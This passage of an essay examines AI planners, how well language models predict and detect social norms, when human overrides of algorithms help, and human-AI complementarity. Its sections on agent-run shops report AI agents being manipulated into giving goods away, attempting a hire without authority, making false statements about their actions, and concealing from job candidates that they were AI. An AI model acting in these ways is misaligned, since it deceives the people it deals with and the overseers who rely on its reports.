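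The planners are right that a program can take account of almost any objection once somebody has voiced it. But adding it as an objective requires a weight, and families who disagree about the timetable will disagree about the weight too. The planners also hoped that the method would free leaders from "the political whims of special interest groups". That worry was fair, because the people who protest may not be the people with most at stake. Families at schools with more disadvantaged pupils were less likely to answer the district's survey, and the parents at the meetings were not necessarily those whose teenagers would have slept longer. A low-income family could also have a teenager who gained from the plan and a younger child who lost.

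To avoid Boston's trouble, a planner would need to predict what people consider acceptable and notice when an unwritten expectation applies to a particular case. Someone would also need the right to settle disagreements. A machine may do well at one of these and badly at another.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an early attempt from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. Crowdworkers had made the judgements, which the researchers took from existing collections. When a user typed in an action, Delphi replied with something like "it's bad" or "you shouldn't".

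Critics replied within weeks. *A Word on Machine Ethics (2021)* pointed out that Delphi presented both medical advice (not to drink soy milk with a soy allergy) and a religious rule (that Mormons should not drink coffee) as moral judgements, without distinguishing them. The critics also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations. Without that definition, nobody knows whose morality the average represents.

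Later researchers asked a narrower, measurable question, which was whether a model can predict how a particular population will rate a behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. A sample of Americans, coincidentally also 555, had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and compared each model's error with each person's distance from the average.

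| Model | Average error, in points | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

These figures use whole-number answers, as the people had to give. When the researchers kept the decimals in GPT-4.5's answers, the model came closer to the average than any of the 555 people.

The comparison favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average rating while people were asked how appropriate the behaviour seemed to them. Suppose five people rate the appropriateness of chewing gum in class as 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5, so a model that predicts 5 makes no error, while the people are 1.6 points away on average, even though none of them misunderstood the question. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person rating appropriateness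 is estimating a shared standard rather than reporting a private taste. That is partly true, but a fairer contest would ask people to guess the average as well. The study does establish that these models predict very well what Americans on average find appropriate.

The models also made similar mistakes. When one rated a scenario too high, the others tended to do the same. Three of the four rated reading in church much too low. They probably took it to mean reading a novel during the service, while the people may have thought of hymns and prayers. An organisation that checked one model's prediction against another's would often miss such errors.

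A national average is of limited use to a planner who has to deal with differences between groups. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between the models' estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

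The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviours. They did badly on talking or reading a newspaper. Using the local language helped only a little. None of the four models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no country, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States.

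Boston's planners would have needed to know even finer differences, between neighbourhoods and between parents at the same school. Nobody has tested models on these, but a model that portrays Algeria as similar to Saudi Arabia may well miss the differences between two Boston schools.

*Beyond Right and Wrong (2026)* found that models overestimate how punitive observers will be, and how quickly they will step in, when someone breaks a norm. A planner with this bias could expect a small breach to cause more anger than it would, and so avoid plans that people would tolerate.

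### Noticing that a norm applies

The testers told the models that there was a norm to estimate. At work nobody tells an agent this, so it has to recognise the norm from what others do. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote group chats in which everyone follows an unstated custom. In one kind of group, friends answer bad news with a practical next step and no sympathy. A model reads the chat and writes the next message.

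Claude Fable 5 followed the custom in 47.4 per cent of 38 chats. Its score rose to 81.6 per cent when the instructions mentioned that a repeated pattern might be relevant, without saying what it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 36.8 to 84.2 per cent with the same hint. So these two models could work out the custom in most chats but often did not look for one. GPT-5.5 changed little with the hint, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. The scores are rough, because there were only 38 chats and one AI model marked all the answers. The chats were also harder than usual, because the researchers had discarded any in which a model's ordinary reply already fitted the custom.

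A custom may also be absent from all training text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community in which a newcomer runs errands, such as ordering at a café counter and leaving, while the others follow an arbitrary hidden rule. The rule might be about which door to leave by or what shape a queue must take. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and trying, the newcomer has to complete errands in new situations without breaking the rule.

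The best model, Claude Opus 5, did this 55.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it 44.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so its difficulty was mostly in finding the rule. People scored 88 per cent, but that figure counts only the best of roughly four attempts at each rule, so it is a better guide to what is possible than to how a typical person would do.

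The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it must keep six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw others come closer 173 times without penalty, but dropped this rule only after it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The difference matters for an agent joining a workplace, because colleagues have to put up with the violations it learns from.

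### Shops run by agents

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version, called Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked it into offering discount codes, it gave some goods away, and it lost money. One employee asked why it offered staff 25 per cent off when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

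Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the second phase, reports that newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the most effective changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, probably because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same weaknesses.

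Some of the remaining mistakes involved rules and permissions that any shopkeeper might face. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, it accepted without evidence one employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. It then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive.

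Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. The customers were also trying to trick Claudius, which few ordinary customers would do. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

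In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Early on, Luna mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan and made false statements about what it had done, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna also chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna could evidently predict that candidates would care about dealing with a machine, and it used that prediction to decide not to tell them.

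Luna was slow to enforce its own rules before its first dismissal, in August 2026, whereas models predict that people will enforce rules harshly. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

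These are single cases, and no human manager ran the same shop for comparison. They fit the group chat results, because in both an agent did much better after somebody told it to look for a rule. A standing instruction to check for rules is easy to add and may fix much of the problem.

### Who may settle a dispute

Andon Labs formally employs everyone at the shop, because it does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. The company would presumably keep this arrangement even if Luna had a perfect memory, because its reason concerns who should have the power to dismiss someone rather than who would predict best.

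One view is that a program can plan for what people will accept if it predicts their preferences well enough. Consultations are meant to find out what people want, but they do this badly because busy and discouraged people stay away. A program that predicted every family's preferences could give equal weight to those who don't respond. In Boston, it might have included the families who never answered the survey. On this view, insisting on meetings and votes would favour people with time to take part.

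Knowing everyone's preferences does not settle what to do when they conflict. For example, if three equally large groups of parents rank the possible start times for a school differently, a program could predict every ranking correctly and still leave open which time to choose.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who leave early for work | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 |
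| Parents who want a normal morning | 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 |
| Parents who must be elsewhere at 8:30 | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 |

Two of the three groups prefer 7:30 to 8:30, two prefer 8:30 to 9:30, and two prefer 9:30 to 7:30. Whichever time the school picks, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. The program could also predict how strongly each parent feels and add up the results, but somebody would have to decide whether adding is the right way to combine them and how to compare one parent's inconvenience with another's.

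The opposing view is that a plan becomes legitimate through a fair procedure among the people it affects. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the example of gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the result is fair, whoever ends up with the money. But they have to place the bets, and nobody may take a player's money just because fair bets could have led to the same result. Similarly, an accurate forecast of a vote does not replace the vote. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas added that people need to take part in the discussion themselves, partly because they come to understand their own interests differently when others question them. The nurses whose shift preferences changed with those of their colleagues are a small example.

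Rawls's betting example fits only part of the Boston dispute. A bet has no correct outcome beyond whatever the betting produces, but early school starts harm teenagers' sleep however people vote. A fair procedure can still reach a bad decision on such questions, where evidence should count for more than opinion.

People seem to care who decides. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models (2026)* used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Participants judged the same division most appropriate whether a person or a language model made it, but they rated the language model's choices as less appropriate overall. The experiment involved small sums, and approval is not the same as legitimacy. Still, the result suggests that a planner that predicts only people's opinions of outcomes will overestimate how well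 they receive its plans.

A defender of prediction can answer that the program should include the wish to have a say among the preferences it predicts. Where that wish is strong, the program's best plan would be to ask people, so the two views lead to much the same plan. Where it is weak, prediction may be enough. Boston's families had no vote on which bus served which stop, and the district used those routes without a comparable revolt, probably because few families noticed much difference in their day.

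A procedure can also fail to win acceptance. Boston had a public engagement process and a unanimous vote by the body with legal authority over start times, and families still rejected the result. Before the vote, they had no chance to see what the criteria meant for them. An optimiser could help by producing a complete timetable for each set of weights, along with the number of buses it needs, so that parents could argue over real alternatives. This would take longer, and the parents might never agree, so the procedure would also need a deadline and a rule for what happens without agreement. Otherwise the existing timetable stays in place by default, and under Boston's, most teenagers started before 8:00.

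## What can a person see in a case that the model misses?

Parents in Boston knew how an early finish at school would affect their working day, but the planner had no objective that covered this. People close to a case often know facts like this. Yet psychologists, who began testing the idea long before schools had automated planners, have mostly found that letting people correct a program does not improve its decisions.

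In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person, such as whether a prisoner will commit another crime. Either an expert weighs the evidence informally, or a clerk puts it into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 such studies. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in at most 16 per cent of the studies. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though an interview is a good chance to learn something that the formula omits.

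Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule the formula. If it gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that the professor has just broken a leg, that person should ignore the formula. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg case" when a person knows a rare, decisive fact that the model does not use.

But people also see exceptions where there are none. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which psychologists had to recognise progressive brain disease from test results. A formula was right in 83 per cent of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent without the formula's answer and in 75 per cent with it, so they would have done better by always following the formula.

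A person who knows something the model doesn't can still make decisions worse by overriding it too often. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse knows a decisive fact about 10 of the 100 it gets wrong. If the nurse overrides the model only for those 10, the number of right answers rises to 910. But suppose the nurse also overrides it for another 60 patients who seem to be exceptions, when the model is 90 per cent accurate for them too. This turns 54 right answers into wrong ones and corrects only 6, so the total falls to 862. On a yes-or-no question, an override helps only where the model is more likely to be wrong than right, and such cases are rare when the model is right 90 per cent of the time.

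### Signal and noise

A person can improve on a model's prediction only if they have information that helps predict the outcome and isn't captured by the model's inputs, and if they use it without adding more error than it removes. Forecasts of quantities show this best because a person can adjust them by a lot or a little.

Suppose a program forecasts how many patients a ward will admit each day. Events on which it has no data, such as an outbreak at a local school, push admissions 4 above the forecast on half of all days and 4 below it on the rest. The head nurse hears about these events and estimates their effect, but the estimate is randomly too high or too low by some amount. The table shows the average squared error, a common measure that gives large misses more weight.

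| Size of the error in the head nurse's estimate | Program alone | Program plus the whole adjustment | Program plus the best fraction of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 patients | 16 | 4 | 3.2 (using 80%) |
| 4 patients | 16 | 16 | 8 (using 50%) |
| 6 patients | 16 | 36 | 11.1 (using 31%) |

If *s* is the size of the push and *n* the size of the nurse's error, using the whole adjustment improves the forecast only when *n* is smaller than *s*. The best fraction of the adjustment to use is *s*² / (*s*² + *n*²). A head nurse who is off by 6 makes the forecast worse by correcting it, but still has useful information, because the hospital could improve the forecast by using about a third of each correction.

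### Testing whether experts know something extra

The program alone is more accurate than the program with the nurse's full corrections, so comparing accuracy would not show that this nurse has information the program lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that can detect such information.

1. Find pairs of cases in which all the model's inputs are the same.
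2. In each pair, swap the expert's two decisions with a probability of one half.
3. Count the errors in the swapped set of decisions, and repeat the process many times.
4. If the expert used nothing beyond the model's inputs, the real decisions should do no better than the swapped ones. If they beat nearly every swapped set, the expert was drawing on something else.

The researchers applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Emergency physicians had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend a risk score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

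| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score looks better than the physicians, since a threshold of 2 would have spared many people a hospital stay and missed very few who needed one. But the physicians seem to have used information that the score leaves out. The test swapped their decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Most swaps did not change the accuracy of the decisions, often because the physicians had admitted both patients. In the 44 pairs where the swap mattered, the physicians had chosen correctly in 42, when without extra information they would have been right in about half. They may, for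 example, have asked patients about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something extra, but it does not show that the knowledge was very useful, because it mattered in so few pairs. Admission may also have affected the outcome. Admitted patients are more likely to have a procedure, which then makes the admission look right. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such effects, though a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure at these hospitals.

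*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) raises a similar problem when it applies this kind of test to college advisers. The test can show that an adviser's choice of whom to help is related to how students later do, but not that the help improved their chances. The researcher therefore also needs other evidence, such as interviews about what the advisers knew.

### Overrides at work

Field studies of overrides mostly find that people have some useful information but override too often. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car spare parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool that chose which products to remove from stock. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A newer product has a short sales history,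 so a merchant's other knowledge is probably more useful there than for a product with years of data.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where software predicted demand and managers then adjusted the figure. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. The ward example suggests why: if every adjustment adds a similar amount of noise, only important news is worth acting on. Raising a forecast was less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales.

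Sometimes a person can see that a model's result is wrong just by looking at it, without special knowledge. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe a textbook that pricing algorithms offered for $23 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and neither program had a sensible upper limit. In another case, a mistake priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small vendors up to £100,000.

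Judges' departures from predictions are harder to evaluate, because nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges in New York City, using data on about 750,000 defendants. The courts assigned cases roughly at random, so these judges saw similar people. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail, until the share of defendants in jail matched a stricter judge's. They estimated that following the algorithm could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to return to court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people.

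Researchers trained a program to imitate judges' decisions from the facts in the file, and it did better than the judges. Whatever made judges depart from their usual practice in a particular case, perhaps their mood or the defendant's manner, was mostly noise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared individual judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cautions that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people. A court that wanted to give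 discretion only to judges like these would need a long record of each judge's overrides.

Both bail studies measure judges by what defendants did after release. A judge who frees a single parent so that the children can stay at home may knowingly accept a higher risk, and that decision can look like an error in such data.

Call workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could check the score against what the caller had said and the family's records.

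In a 2022 study of the same kind of screening, Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation was 9 per cent with the workers and would have been 20 per cent with the algorithm alone.

People do not always correct a program in this way. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring a program were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. It also cites research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention.

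People may have less to add to a language model's judgement, because the models have learned from much of what people have read. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 models on questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong. When both predicted the results of 43 social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and the people's forecasts were more accurate. The forecasting questions were mostly about public matters, whereas a head nurse who has just spoken to a colleague's father knows something that no model could have read.

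### Learning from drivers

If people's private information affects what they do, a program might learn it by copying them. Amazon's delivery drivers often depart from the routes its software proposes, because they know which roads are awkward and where they can park. In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. *2021 Amazon last mile routing research challenge* (Merchan, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covers 9,184 routes that drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas.

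Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the entry that won the $100,000 first prize. They tested their ideas on 1,107 routes that Amazon rated as high quality and on which the driver delivered every package. By Amazon's estimates of the time between stops, the drivers' routes averaged 204 minutes of travel and the shortest possible routes averaged 181.

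Amazon divides each area into small zones, and drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next. Cook and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest route that followed this rule, then added other rules, such as visiting zones in the same order as on a similar past route. The competition's score measures how much a route differs from the one the driver actually took, so zero is a perfect match.

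| Predicted route | Score |
|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest possible route | 0.070 |
| Shortest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| With all the rules drawn from past routes | 0.020 |
| Shortest route using the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The last row is a benchmark, since nobody knows the driver's zone order in advance. It shows that a driver's route differs from the shortest one mostly in the order of the zones.

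Amazon did not release the routes that its software had proposed, so, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge, the patterns the program learned may come from that software instead of the drivers. The program also had little chance to learn about parking or awkward roads, because the same street or stop seldom appeared on more than one route.

Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, used the same data to learn rules that people can read. Their program estimated how strongly drivers at each depot preferred to stay within a group of related zones, and how willing they were to move between any two zones. This improved the score on 3,072 test routes from 0.0633 to 0.0533, about 16 per cent, though the winning entry had reached 0.0248 in the competition. Without the rules, predicted routes crossed between the larger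 groups of zones at least 24 per cent more often than the drivers did, but with them the difference was no more than 4 per cent. However, the researchers wrote the possible rules themselves, and the program only set their weights.

A program that copies drivers also copies habits that the company may not want. By Amazon's estimated times, the drivers on the 1,107 routes missed 647 delivery windows, almost as many as computed routes that ignored the windows. When Cook and colleagues added the windows to their full set of rules, the predictions got worse. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the competition for leaving out the total cost of a route, a main concern for companies. For one route, it gives an alternative with a similar structure that takes 174.5 minutes instead of 177.

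### Street-level algorithms

A driver changes course on the day, but a program that learns from drivers changes only after somebody has collected their routes and retrained it. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) built a theory around this delay in *Street-Level Algorithms*. They started from the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called police officers, teachers and benefits officials "street-level bureaucrats" because they turn general policy into decisions about particular people.

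When such an official meets a new kind of case, they can think about what a category is for and redraw it before deciding. Hart's park keeper can do this on first seeing an electric toy car. A trained classifier will put the toy car in whichever category it most resembles. Its category boundaries change only after it has made a wrong decision, somebody has noticed, and the developers have corrected it. In one of the paper's examples, YouTube's automated system for deciding which videos may carry advertising penalised videos by transgender people about their own lives. A moderator who understood why the rule existed could have seen that such videos were not its target.

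Waymo's cars fit this theory closely, since the company updated their software only after they had driven into roadworks. Language models fit it less well, because a model that moderates videos can receive the policy and the case together as text and reason about the policy's purpose before it answers. The claim that an algorithm can refine its criteria only after the decision is no longer true of such a system.

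The evidence on whether models actually do this when they should is indirect. In the simulated community with hidden rules, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up a mistaken rule only after being penalised itself. Alkhatib and Bernstein described the same pattern, although here the correction came within the same session and needed no retraining. In the group chats, Claude Fable 5 often missed the unstated custom until a hint prompted it to look for one. Current models therefore seem fairly good at adjusting a category but much worse at noticing that a case does not fit it.

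A direct test would give officials and models the same written policy and a mix of ordinary cases and cases its writers did not foresee. It should count unjustified exceptions as well as missed ones. Otherwise a model that made an exception for every sympathetic applicant would score well, despite making the same mistake as the clinicians who overrode a good formula.

An official who redraws a category usually remembers doing so and can tell colleagues. When a language model reinterprets a policy in one conversation, the decision is lost to later ones unless its developers store it where later runs will read it. Luna, the shop manager in San Francisco, even lost track of a policy it had written itself. Copies of one model could also interpret the same category differently, as New York's strict and lenient judges treated similar defendants differently. A shared record of past rulings would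 help with both problems, as precedents do in the courts, but someone would have to decide which rulings should bind later cases.

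## When do a person and a machine together beat either alone?

For yes-or-no questions, counting cases is enough to show whether a person's overrides do more good than harm. Campagner and colleagues give each case a three-digit code, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The digits stand, in order, for the person's first judgement, the machine's answer and the final decision. In four of the eight possible codes, the person and the machine disagree.

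| Code | What happened |
|---|---|
| 101 | Only the person was right, and the decision followed the person. |
| 010 | Only the machine was right, and the decision followed the person. |
| 011 | Only the machine was right, and the decision followed the machine. |
| 100 | Only the person was right, and the decision followed the machine. |

Human Correction means that when the person and the machine disagree and the decision follows the person, the person is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic Correction means that when they disagree and the decision follows the machine, the machine is right more often than wrong.

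Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The two conditions together are then equivalent to complementarity:

1. Cases where the person and the machine agree add the same amount to all three scores, so only disagreements can separate the scores.
2. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement.
3. Compare the final decisions with the machine's answers. They differ only where the decision followed the person. The final decisions gain one right answer for each 101 and lose one for each 010, so they beat the machine exactly when Human Correction holds.
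4. Compare the final decisions with the person's first judgements. They differ only where the decision followed the machine. The final decisions gain one right answer for each 011 and lose one for each 100, so they beat the person exactly when Algorithmic Correction holds.
5. Complementarity means beating both, so it occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough for the team to beat both, because a team that beats the machine also beats the person. A head nurse working with a planner that is more accurate than the nurse therefore has to make more right changes to its shifts than wrong ones. If the person is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough.

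People sometimes abandon an answer that the machine shares. In cases coded 110, the shared answer was right and the final one is wrong, while in cases coded 001 the reverse is true. The net loss is the number of 110 cases minus the number of 001 cases. For complementarity, 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 must both exceed that net loss.

### Knee scans and bowel lesions

Campagner and colleagues applied this test to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The table shows the counts for two of the studies.

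| Code | Knee scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 947 | 6,464 |
| 101 | 202 | 954 |
| 010 | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | 21 | 540 |
| 110 | 11 | 173 |
| 001 | 1 | 245 |
| 000 | 82 | 1,126 |
| Accuracy of the clinicians alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. Their final decisions were slightly better than their first judgements but worse than the AI's answers, because Human Correction failed. When they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Algorithmic Correction held, since they were right 46 times and wrong 21 times when they switched to the AI's answer. When their first answer matched the AI's, they changed 11 right answers to wrong ones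 and corrected only one wrong answer. Overall, they gave 46 fewer right answers than the AI alone, a net loss of 36 from overriding it and 10 from changing answers they had shared with it.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of lesions with help from a real AI tool. When they disagreed with the tool, they kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right in 954 of those cases. They switched to the tool's answer 1,367 times and were right in 827. Both conditions therefore held. They also changed some answers that they and the tool had agreed on, which corrected 245 wrong answers and made 173 right ones wrong. Their final decisions were right 775 more times than the AI's answers and 359 more times than their own first judgements.

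The study describes twelve radiologists reading 120 scans, which would give 1,440 judgements, but the knee counts add up to 1,548.

### The dominance trap

The clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". When a machine is much more accurate than a person, the two together have little room to improve on it unless the person can identify the broken-leg cases where it errs. They also suggest that such a machine discourages people from correcting it.

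In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 74 per cent of disagreements with the AI, and were wrong in 57 per cent of those cases. The endoscopists in the colorectal study, who achieved complementarity, kept theirs in only 47 per cent. These counts do not support the idea that the clinicians in the four failures corrected the AI too little.

Suppose a person is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the person's.

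| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements | Disagreements where the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 160 (50%) |
| 90% | 260 | 80 (31%) |
| 95% | 230 | 40 (17%) |

Human Correction requires the person to be right in more than half of the overrides. With a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, the person only has to choose slightly better than at random among the disagreements. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same person, with the same skill and knowledge, has to find the 40 useful overrides while making fewer than 40 bad ones among the other 190.

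The person needs a good sense of when their own judgement is likely to be right, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. But people can use advice far from perfectly and still do better with the machine than either would alone. In one of the successful studies, clinicians rated how active ulcerative colitis was. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they rejected its advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times. The final decisions were still right 84 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for the clinicians alone and 80 per cent for the AI alone, because the clinicians' other overrides were good enough to make up for this.

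Seven studies are too few to show how common the trap is, and they were not designed to test it. All four failures involved simulated AI, while two of the three successes involved real tools, so the kind of AI may also have mattered.

### The average result

A much larger collection of experiments shows the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

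Because the experiments used different measures, the analysis expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points from person to person, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for studies, read them, extract the numbers and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results of the system's October run, which covers only generative AI, such as language models. Almost none of the studies in that run appeared in the earlier analysis.

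| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the comparison with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 does not show that teamwork is getting worse, because the margins of error overlap and the studies differ.

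The 171 results are less than a tenth of the 2026 total, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Such experiments can show that people do better with the machine, but not whether the two together do better than the machine alone. An organisation that must keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons may need only the comparison with people alone. One that could automate the task also needs to know how well the machine performs by itself.

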